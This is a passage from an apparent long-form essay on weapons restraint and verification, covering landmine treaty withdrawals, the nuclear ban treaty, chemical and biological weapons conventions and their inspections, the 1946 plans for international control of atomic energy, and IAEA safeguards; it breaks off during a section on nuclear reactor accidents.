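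The decisions soon led to orders. Finland destroyed more than a million mines after joining the treaty. It now plans to buy a million new ones from Finnish manufacturers for €100 million (Militarnyi, *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million*, 2026). Poland also plans to resume production, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that the two countries' combined plans involve millions of mines. In October 2026 a campaign group urged the United Nations, the European Union, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to oppose the purchases (Perttula, *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat*, 2026).

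Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. The drafters included this rule to stop governments from leaving just when they wanted to use mines. President Volodymyr Zelensky nevertheless signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, and in July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

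The treaty has no provision for suspension, and both Canada and the United Nations have rejected Ukraine's argument. They are right about the law, but no other member is fighting an invading army that has mined so much of its land. Almost a quarter of Ukraine may now contain mines or other unexploded weapons. The treaty also provides no penalty for breaking it, and the ICBL's researchers have found that Ukraine is using mines.

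The withdrawals support Jervis's argument that fear of being exploited undermines restraint. Casualties were rising when the five countries left, so sympathy alone should have strengthened their commitment, but fear of Russia mattered more. Their promise never to use mines "under any circumstances" also mattered, because it is hard to keep if a government thinks an invasion is possible.

The damage has so far been limited. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, and its foreign minister publicly regretted Finland's decision. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, and the treaty has 162 members, down from 164 at the start of 2025. The governments that left announced their withdrawal and waited out the notice period instead of building stocks in secret, which suggests they took the treaty seriously. But they were also the members that had thought hardest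 about using mines, and the new members, except perhaps Lebanon, are unlikely to need them soon.

### The same method applied to nuclear weapons

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in Australia in 2007 and modelled itself on the landmine campaign. ICAN grew out of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a doctors' group that had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Norway, Mexico and Austria held three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. Experts told the delegates that no relief organisation could treat the survivors of even one explosion over a city, and that a war between two smaller nuclear powers could cause famine far away.

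The campaign for the 2017 nuclear treaty appealed more to fear than the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had. Many of its supporters came from countries with no nuclear enemy, but a distant nuclear war could still ruin their harvests. Nuclear tests had also harmed citizens of some of these countries, such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati. These countries had good reason to be afraid, but they had no nuclear weapons to give up.

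In December 2016 the United Nations General Assembly voted to start negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed countries boycotted the negotiations, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021.

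Members of the 2017 treaty may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, host another country's nuclear weapons, or help anyone do what the treaty forbids. They must also assist victims of nuclear use and testing in their territory. A nuclear-armed country can join after destroying its weapons, or join first and destroy them on an agreed timetable. Members would have to choose an international authority to verify this, and they have not yet done so.

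By late 2025, 99 countries had signed or joined the 2017 nuclear treaty, and 74 of them were full members. In *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, Perera (2026) puts the number at 101, which probably also includes countries that have signed without ratifying. None of these countries is nuclear-armed or a member of NATO.

The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The delegates adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they criticized "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and described nuclear weapons as a threat to every country's security, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes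 with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also called on all other countries to join the treaty.

### Stigma, investors and the countries outside

Supporters argue that the treaty can work without the nuclear powers by making their weapons harder to justify. *Seismic Impact* (Reed 2024) presents it as part of a long effort to delegitimize possessing nuclear weapons as well as using them. This goes further than the nuclear taboo, which concerns only use. The process is slow, and after five years in force the treaty has had little time to change how officials in Washington or Moscow think.

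Banks and pension funds could respond sooner, because they can stop investing in a company even if their government hasn't signed the treaty. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. ICAN and its Dutch partner PAX counted just over 300 financial institutions with large investments in the main nuclear weapons companies in 2022, and about 260 in 2025.

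Cluster munitions offer an encouraging precedent. Textron, the last American company making them, stopped in 2016, although the United States had never joined the convention. Investors had shunned the company for years, but Textron blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting sales approved. The US government had just blocked a transfer to Saudi Arabia. Nuclear weapons companies are less exposed to this kind of pressure because their governments are committed to buying for decades and pay much of the development costs, and because arms companies' shares have risen sharply since 2022.

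Critics reply that the treaty binds only countries without nuclear weapons. Nearly all its members had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any, so the new obligations mostly concern threatening to use nuclear weapons, hosting those of other countries, assisting banned activities and aiding victims. The landmine treaty also lacked the largest powers, but its members had tens of millions of mines to destroy. The nuclear treaty has not led to the destruction of any warheads. South Africa, a member that once had six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990, decades before the treaty was adopted.

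The pressure also falls unevenly, because ICAN can lobby parliaments and pension funds in Western Europe but has no comparable way to influence Russia, China or North Korea. If it succeeded only in NATO countries, it could weaken NATO's deterrent while leaving its rivals' intact. Supporters answer that deterrence might fail anyway, and that countries which would suffer from a nuclear war have a right to object to the risk. That is a fair argument for the treaty as a protest, but it gives a nuclear-armed government little reason to disarm before its rivals do.

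Since the invasion of Ukraine, European governments have moved away from the treaty. Sweden voted for it in 2017, declined to sign in 2019, and in 2024 joined NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence. Germany and Norway observed the members' first two meetings but stayed away from the third, in New York in March 2025. The treaty is more likely to bring practical results for people harmed by past tests, because its members can help them without the nuclear powers' consent. Helping them on any scale will require funding, which the members did not agree on at the New York meeting.

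## Chemical and biological weapons: two bans, one with inspections

In 1925, long before the campaign against landmines, governments agreed not to use poison gas or germs in war, weapons that people found horrifying. Two later treaties banned the weapons themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has some of the most intrusive in any treaty. Both kinds of weapon carry a heavy stigma, so comparing the treaties gives some idea of what stigma can do without verification.

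### From the trenches to the Geneva Protocol

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the French lines. Britain and France soon used gas too. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1% of the military dead, and injured about a million. Shells and bullets killed far more, but the sight of men choking or blinded made a lasting impression.

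The political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that luck and commercial lobbying, as well as that revulsion, helped bring about a ban. A declaration at The Hague in 1899 had banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before any army had one, and the delegates accepted it largely because they did not expect it to matter. After the First World War, chemical companies in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs against foreign competitors, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated the horrors of future gas attacks. Opponents of gas were giving the same warnings, and the lobbying backfired by reviving demands for a ban.

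At a conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on the first use of poison gas, although a committee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The other delegates thought the ban repeated earlier ones and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but it became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of June 1925.

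The Protocol forbids using poisonous gas and "bacteriological methods" in war, but not making or storing them, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union read the Protocol as a promise not to strike first and went on developing biological weapons. American chemical manufacturers lobbied against ratification. In the original Senate debate, Senator David Reed argued that gas was more humane than shrapnel, because gas blinded an enemy "for an hour or so" while shrapnel tore him apart. The US Senate did not approve the Protocol until 1974.

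### Why armies did not use gas in the Second World War

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, which suggests that fear of retaliation protected better-armed countries. In Europe, both sides had large stocks and warned each other that they would retaliate. Only Germany had nerve agents, which were much deadlier than the older gases, but its chemists wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too.

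Price and Tannenwald think fear of retaliation does not fully explain why armies refrained from using gas in the Second World War. The United States did not use it against Japanese troops dug into caves on Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and, in their view, there was no threat of retaliation. Both sides in Europe had reason to fear retaliation for bombing cities, but they bombed them anyway. Price and Tannenwald argue that legal and moral opposition between the wars had stopped armies from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon, which left them poorly prepared to use it.

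Between the wars, governments condemned gas, the bombing of civilians, and submarine attacks on merchant ships. All three carried a stigma in 1939, but only the restraint on gas lasted. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) examines how governments responded when someone accidentally broke one of these restraints. In August 1940, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day.

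Governments played down incidents involving gas during the Second World War. When Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge in 1939, killing several Germans, the German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the gas. The Allies censored reports of the disaster. Britain also played down reports that Japan was using gas in China.

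Legro's explanation is that neither army wanted to fight with gas. British officers disliked a technical weapon that brought civilian chemists into their work, and German plans depended on fast advances that gas would have slowed. The British air force had built itself around bombing, but when Churchill had his commanders study gas attacks on Germany in 1944, it did not want to give up explosives and firebombs to make room for gas.

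Fear of retaliation and the generals' lack of interest best explain why Germany did not use gas in battle. Personal revulsion cannot have held back Adolf Hitler, whose government murdered more than a million people with gas in its death camps. Stigma probably mattered more in the United States, where President Franklin Roosevelt said in 1943 that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas and refused to use it first. But Japan could have retaliated against China, so the Pacific war is not a perfect test of stigma. The strongest case for stigma is that it worked in the 1920s and 1930s, when armies were deciding which weapons to plan around.

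### Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons

By the 1960s the United States had a stockpile of biological weapons, including anthrax. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give them up and limit its biological research to defence. His reason, given in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), was that such weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He warned that they might cause global epidemics and harm future generations.

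This was fear of the weapon itself, since a contagious germ can infect the army that releases it. A government may therefore be better off without it whatever its rivals do. Nixon had other reasons too. The United States had drawn much criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near a nerve gas testing ground in Utah. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from developing a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying in private that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

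Nixon treated gas differently from biological weapons. He promised not to use it first and sent the Geneva Protocol back to the Senate, but he kept the American stockpile. If revulsion had been his main motive, he would probably have given up both kinds of weapon. The generals saw some use for gas and needed it to deter the Soviets from using theirs.

Nixon made the decision without asking the Soviet Union to do the same, so it was not coordinated restraint. He said that American intelligence agencies would watch other countries' programmes carefully, so the United States would not be "vulnerable to surprise", but they missed most of what came next.

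### The Soviet programme

Britain had already proposed a treaty banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed Britain's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The United States had little to lose from a weak treaty, since it was already destroying its own biological weapons.

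The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, make or keep biological weapons, but they may keep germs in amounts suited to peaceful purposes such as vaccine research. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of 1971, as the treaty neared completion, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, many of them run by Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Western biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions for gene splicing, while Soviet scientists were trying to use the same technique to make germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics. At least seven factories were kept ready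 to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The Soviet Union had no reliable way to deliver them to most of the United States, so Leitenberg concludes that the likely targets were in Europe and China.

Leitenberg gives more weight to a small group of senior scientists, officers and arms-industry officials than to fear of a secret American programme in explaining the Soviet decision to run a secret germ-weapons programme. The FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to feed the Soviet Union false reports that the United States was still making germ weapons after 1969. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that these reports did not affect the decision. Without inspections, the Soviet programme was much easier to hide, whatever the motives behind it.

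In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a breach in 1980 but could not send inspectors, and several American scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which infected meat could not explain. The team published its findings in 1994, 15 years after the leak.

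The West learned much more from a senior Soviet scientist who defected in October 1989. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to end the programme. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about it, but he repeatedly denied it existed. In 1987 he had let American inspectors live outside a Soviet missile factory. But by 1990 he was politically weaker, and letting foreigners inspect the germ programme would have exposed years of lying, because it had been illegal since the day the convention took effect.

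Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military laboratories, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks on access until they ended in 1996. American and European aid did bring outsiders into the former Biopreparat institutes, where they found legitimate civilian work. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed, and nobody outside Russia could be sure that the programme had ended.

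### How the chemical inspections work

Gas returned to large-scale war in the 1980s, when Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. In March 1988 an attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed as many as 5,000 people. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, when it claimed self-defence. Price and Tannenwald note that Iraq did not argue, as Senator Reed once had, that gas was humane. They see this as a sign that the stigma had grown. Foreign governments nevertheless did little to punish Iraq during the war.

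The attacks gave governments a reason to finish a treaty they had been negotiating for years, and the end of the Cold War made inspections easier to accept. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Members must declare their stocks and weapons factories, then destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watch.

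Many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts them into three schedules according to the danger they pose and how much industry needs them.

| Schedule | Peaceful use | Examples | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A country may hold one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and protection |
| 2 | Limited | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declarations and inspections above set amounts; no trade with non-members |
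| 3 | Large-scale | Phosgene, used in plastics | Sites declare output above 30 tonnes a year and may face inspection above 200 tonnes |

The schedules determine which plants inspectors visit. The ban is wider and covers any poisonous chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. Chlorine, which cities use to disinfect drinking water, is on none of the schedules, but a bomb filled with it is illegal.

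Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If a member suspects a hidden one, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The inspected country cannot refuse, but it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site. The country may also cover equipment, remove secret papers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. These rules protect unrelated secrets, but the delay also gives a violator time to clean up. No member is known to have requested such an inspection, partly because a failed search would embarrass the accuser.

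### Why chemical companies helped and drug companies resisted

The American chemical industry had opposed the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s but supported the new convention. During the negotiations, companies opened plants for trial inspections and helped write rules that protected their trade secrets. They earned little from chemical weapons, and the discovery that Western firms had sold Iraq ingredients for poison gas had damaged the industry's reputation. The convention also restricts trade with countries outside it, and the industry's trade association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The industry's support made it much harder for opponents to argue that inspections would ruin American business. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

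From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. Drug and biotechnology companies feared that visitors would learn their secrets. A sample from a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, might contain a strain that had taken years to develop. Chemical companies had secrets too, but inspectors could often check a plant for a few known substances and compare the amounts it bought, used and sold. Comparing amounts works poorly for germs, because someone can grow a large batch from a single vial.

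The industry was only partly responsible for the failure. Daley lists disputes over biodefence and export controls as well as commercial secrecy. Daley also notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so it is hard to tell from the equipment what it is for. American officials worried that inspectors would expose research on defending against germ attacks, some of which looked uncomfortably close to weapons work. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and copied a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat.

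The United States had rejected the draft protocol that July, arguing that it would endanger secrets without catching cheats. The second objection had some merit, since much of the Soviet programme had operated inside institutes that also did civilian research. But when American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991, what they saw strengthened their suspicions, even though their hosts had hidden a great deal. Inspections under the protocol would probably have made a large programme riskier, though not impossible.

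In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Public fear of germ weapons rose sharply, but that December the American government proposed ending the protocol talks, and they never resumed in the same form. The fear instead led governments to fund vaccines, drugs and biodefence laboratories, which they could do without trusting one another.

### What the inspectors destroyed

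On 7 July 2023, workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American chemical weapon. This completed the destruction of all the stocks that members had declared, a total of 72,304.34 tonnes, according to the OPCW (2023). The organisation then had 193 members, and four countries remained outside. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* puts declared stocks at nearly 30,000 tonnes for the United States and roughly 40,000 for Russia, together almost all of the total.

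The United States took 26 years to destroy its chemical weapons instead of the ten it had been allowed. Public fear was one cause of the delay. People who lived near the depots did not want the army to burn nerve gas close to their homes, and Congress made the army look for other methods. A plant in Kentucky broke down most of the poison with chemicals instead.

The United States and Russia had both lost interest in chemical weapons by the 1990s, so the Chemical Weapons Convention did not make them give up weapons they badly wanted. But its inspections gave each country proof that the other was destroying its declared stock. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so Russia's neighbours still have to rely on its word that it is complying.

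### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

Syria had not joined the convention when its army fired sarin into suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013, killing hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes. Under an American-Russian deal that September, Syria joined and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. That autumn, *Taboo or Not Taboo 2* (Price, 2013) argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo on gas, citing the international outcry and the denials by both sides in the war that they had used chemical weapons.

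Later events were less encouraging. Syrian forces dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns for years and used sarin again in April 2017. The government kept denying that it used chemical weapons, which suggests that it recognised the stigma but thought gas was worth using anyway. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, attacked other sites in 2018. Russia used its Security Council veto to end an investigation that had blamed the Syrian government, so OPCW members gave the OPCW the power to say who was responsible. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member.

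After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, its successor let inspectors look for the chemical weapons Assad had hidden. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews (2026), in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*). In August its teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria's state news agency announced on 26 November that the country had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). Inspectors had questioned Assad's declaration for a decade, but they could not find and destroy the missing weapons until a friendlier government took power.

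Russia is a harder case because it is too powerful to bomb and can veto action by the Security Council. In March 2018 someone smeared Novichok, a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a similar poisoning in August 2020. Russia denied both attacks.

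The OPCW confirmed the type of poison in both cases, which made the denials less convincing. In 2019 its members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change ever made to the schedules. But Russia had declared its last chemical weapons destroyed in 2017, and a count of declared stocks would not reveal a few grams made for an assassination or the laboratory that produced them. The United States has since accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian trenches. OPCW laboratories have found tear gas, which the convention also forbids as a method of warfare, in samples from the front.

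### Stigma with and without verification

Daley writes that the Biological Weapons Convention still had no standing verification system as of August 2026. In September 2025, President Donald Trump had promised the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to verify the convention with the help of artificial intelligence. AI tools might make suspicious activity easier to spot, but Russia would still have to let inspectors into its military laboratories.

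Chemical weapons have been used more often than biological ones, even though only the chemical ban has inspections, which suggests that verification is not the main thing preventing attacks. Researchers have not confirmed a large biological attack by any government since Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War, while gas has killed thousands of people since 1980. Germs act slowly and can spread back to the attacker, whereas gas can quickly drive people out of trenches and cellars. These practical differences probably explain more of the gap in use than any difference in stigma does.

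Verification had a larger effect on which weapons governments kept. Stigma without inspections led the Soviet Union to hide its germ weapons rather than give them up. Inspectors gave the United States and Russia enough confidence to destroy about 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and gave other governments evidence against Syria. Inspectors could not make anyone act on that evidence, and countries were much more willing to punish Syria than Russia.

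## Civilian nuclear energy: international ownership, inspections and national bans

The chemical industry accepted inspectors partly because it earned little from chemical weapons. Nuclear energy was harder to control because people expected great wealth from it and much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. A reactor that generates electricity also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it further for use in weapons. In 1946 governments discussed giving the most dangerous work to an international owner. They later settled for inspections, and several countries then gave up nuclear power on their own after accidents frightened their voters.

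### The plans of 1946

Soon after Hiroshima, many Americans, including officials, believed that any future major war would wipe out cities. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue that this fear and the recent experience of World War II turned ideas that would normally have seemed naive into official policy. Public pressure led Truman to commit the United States in principle to international control of atomic energy before his secretary of state had sought concessions from Moscow in return.

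In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had headed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory during the war, led its consultants and drafted much of the plan they finished that March.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It rejects inspection as the main safeguard because, if any country could mine uranium or make plutonium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge that country's intentions. Under international ownership, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, and other countries would see a "red light" long before a bomb existed. The authority would also do its own research, because a body that only policed others would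 soon know too little to recognise new dangers. It would spread its plants among many countries so that none would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed.

Countries would keep ordinary research and the safer reactors. Oppenheimer's group thought the authority could supply these with "denatured" fuel, which would be mixed with another isotope to make it useless in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible, so the line between safe and dangerous reactors was much less clear than the plan assumed.

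Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch made the plan tougher and friendlier to business. In his 14 June speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he doubted that fear would be enough: "The terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them." He wanted swift punishment that no great power could veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a very different proposal five days later.

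| | Oppenheimer's group | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
| Uranium mines | The authority owns them | Private companies may run them under supervision | Countries keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in stages, with no fixed date | The United States gives them up once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
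| Cheating | No set penalties | Punishment without a veto | Each country sets its own penalties, and the veto stays |

### Why international control failed

The two governments disagreed mainly about who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while American factories could go on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the secret of its scientific progress, and the United States asked to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. A survey could also have shown American bombers where to strike, a danger of inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe. Under Gromyko's plan, however, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was building.

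Joseph Stalin probably did not want any agreement. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an account of documents from Stalin's files, records that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But one of his scientific advisers had just warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, so the proposal was probably meant to improve the country's image. In December ten members of the United Nations commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could not pass.

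American support was also shallow. Many officials hoped to use the bomb as a bargaining tool and expected to stay ahead for years, although the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, yet 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 made people even less willing to share it. Fear also led some people to favour threatening war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a former pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb.

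Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had so many causes that better diplomacy would not have prevented it. They admit that the Soviet side is less well documented, but Stalin's crash programme supports their conclusion. By their account, he seemed to fear neither the bomb's effects nor an arms race. Fear in only one country could not restrain both, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

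### Reactors in exchange for inspections

Eisenhower proposed a more modest arrangement in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not use it for weapons, a combination some people now propose copying for artificial intelligence. The agency does not own mines or power stations, so it resembles the police body that Oppenheimer's group had thought would not work.

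The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, made those checks part of a bargain. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by then kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. In return they could build reactors and trade in nuclear equipment and fuel. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only countries that never joined.

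The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better example of coordinated restraint than the landmine ban. West Germany, Japan and Sweden could all have built a bomb, and each had more reason to do without one if its neighbours did too. Fear of a wider spread led the United States and the Soviet Union to draft the treaty. Only nine countries have the bomb today, far fewer than Kennedy had feared. The superpowers' promises to defend their allies probably did as much as the treaty to keep the number low. Governments also had a commercial reason to comply, because they wanted foreign reactors and fuel.

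The IAEA calls its checks safeguards, and they begin with bookkeeping. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors calculate how much is missing:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At a power station, inspectors can account for the fuel easily by counting whole rods. Plants that extract plutonium from used fuel dissolve it in acid, so inspectors there have to measure the material instead. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error, enough for ten bombs.

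Inspectors therefore check more than the accounting records. They compare each plant with its declared design, put seals on containers and wipe surfaces to collect traces of uranium or plutonium. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field checks and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

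### Where safeguards failed

India's 1974 nuclear test showed that civilian trade could help a weapons programme. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its promise to Canada was too vague to prevent the test. The exporting countries responded by agreeing on stricter rules for nuclear exports.

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but broke it by secretly running a large bomb programme, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Part of the programme was at a site they had visited regularly, but they had gone only to the buildings that Iraq declared. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit other places, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

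By the end of 2024, 137 countries without nuclear weapons had accepted both full IAEA safeguards and the Additional Protocol, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had accepted only full safeguards. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*, a reprint of an agency report, says that the IAEA judged all nuclear material to be in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For 61 others, it reached that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still checking for undeclared nuclear activities.

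In North Korea, inspectors detected the cheating but could not stop it. In 1992, their samples showed that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. It refused a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Syria blocked a full investigation for years after Israel bombed a suspected secret reactor there in 2007. In August 2026, the government that replaced Assad agreed with the IAEA on steps to settle the remaining questions (Hadawe, 2026, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*).

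Iran is the most urgent problem. IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places Iran had never declared. Before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA (2025) said in November that its inspectors were back in the country but not yet at the bombed sites. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported in June that Iran had still not told the agency how much of the uranium had survived or where it was. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said a new interim accord with the United States required inspections, but an Iranian minister had just denied that Iran planned to allow them.

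Oppenheimer's group was right that inspectors cannot stop a determined government, but it underestimated what they could achieve. No country is known to have secretly taken enough declared material for a bomb while it was under inspection. Iraq and Syria hid their work, and North Korea made the plutonium for its tests outside effective inspection. Having to evade inspectors makes a bomb slower and riskier to build, which is often enough to deter a government that is unsure it wants one.

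### Three accidents

Three accidents did more than the fear of bombs to turn the public against reactors. In March 1979 a stuck valve let part of the fuel melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. More than 100,000 people fled, though little radiation escaped and researchers have not established that it killed anyone.

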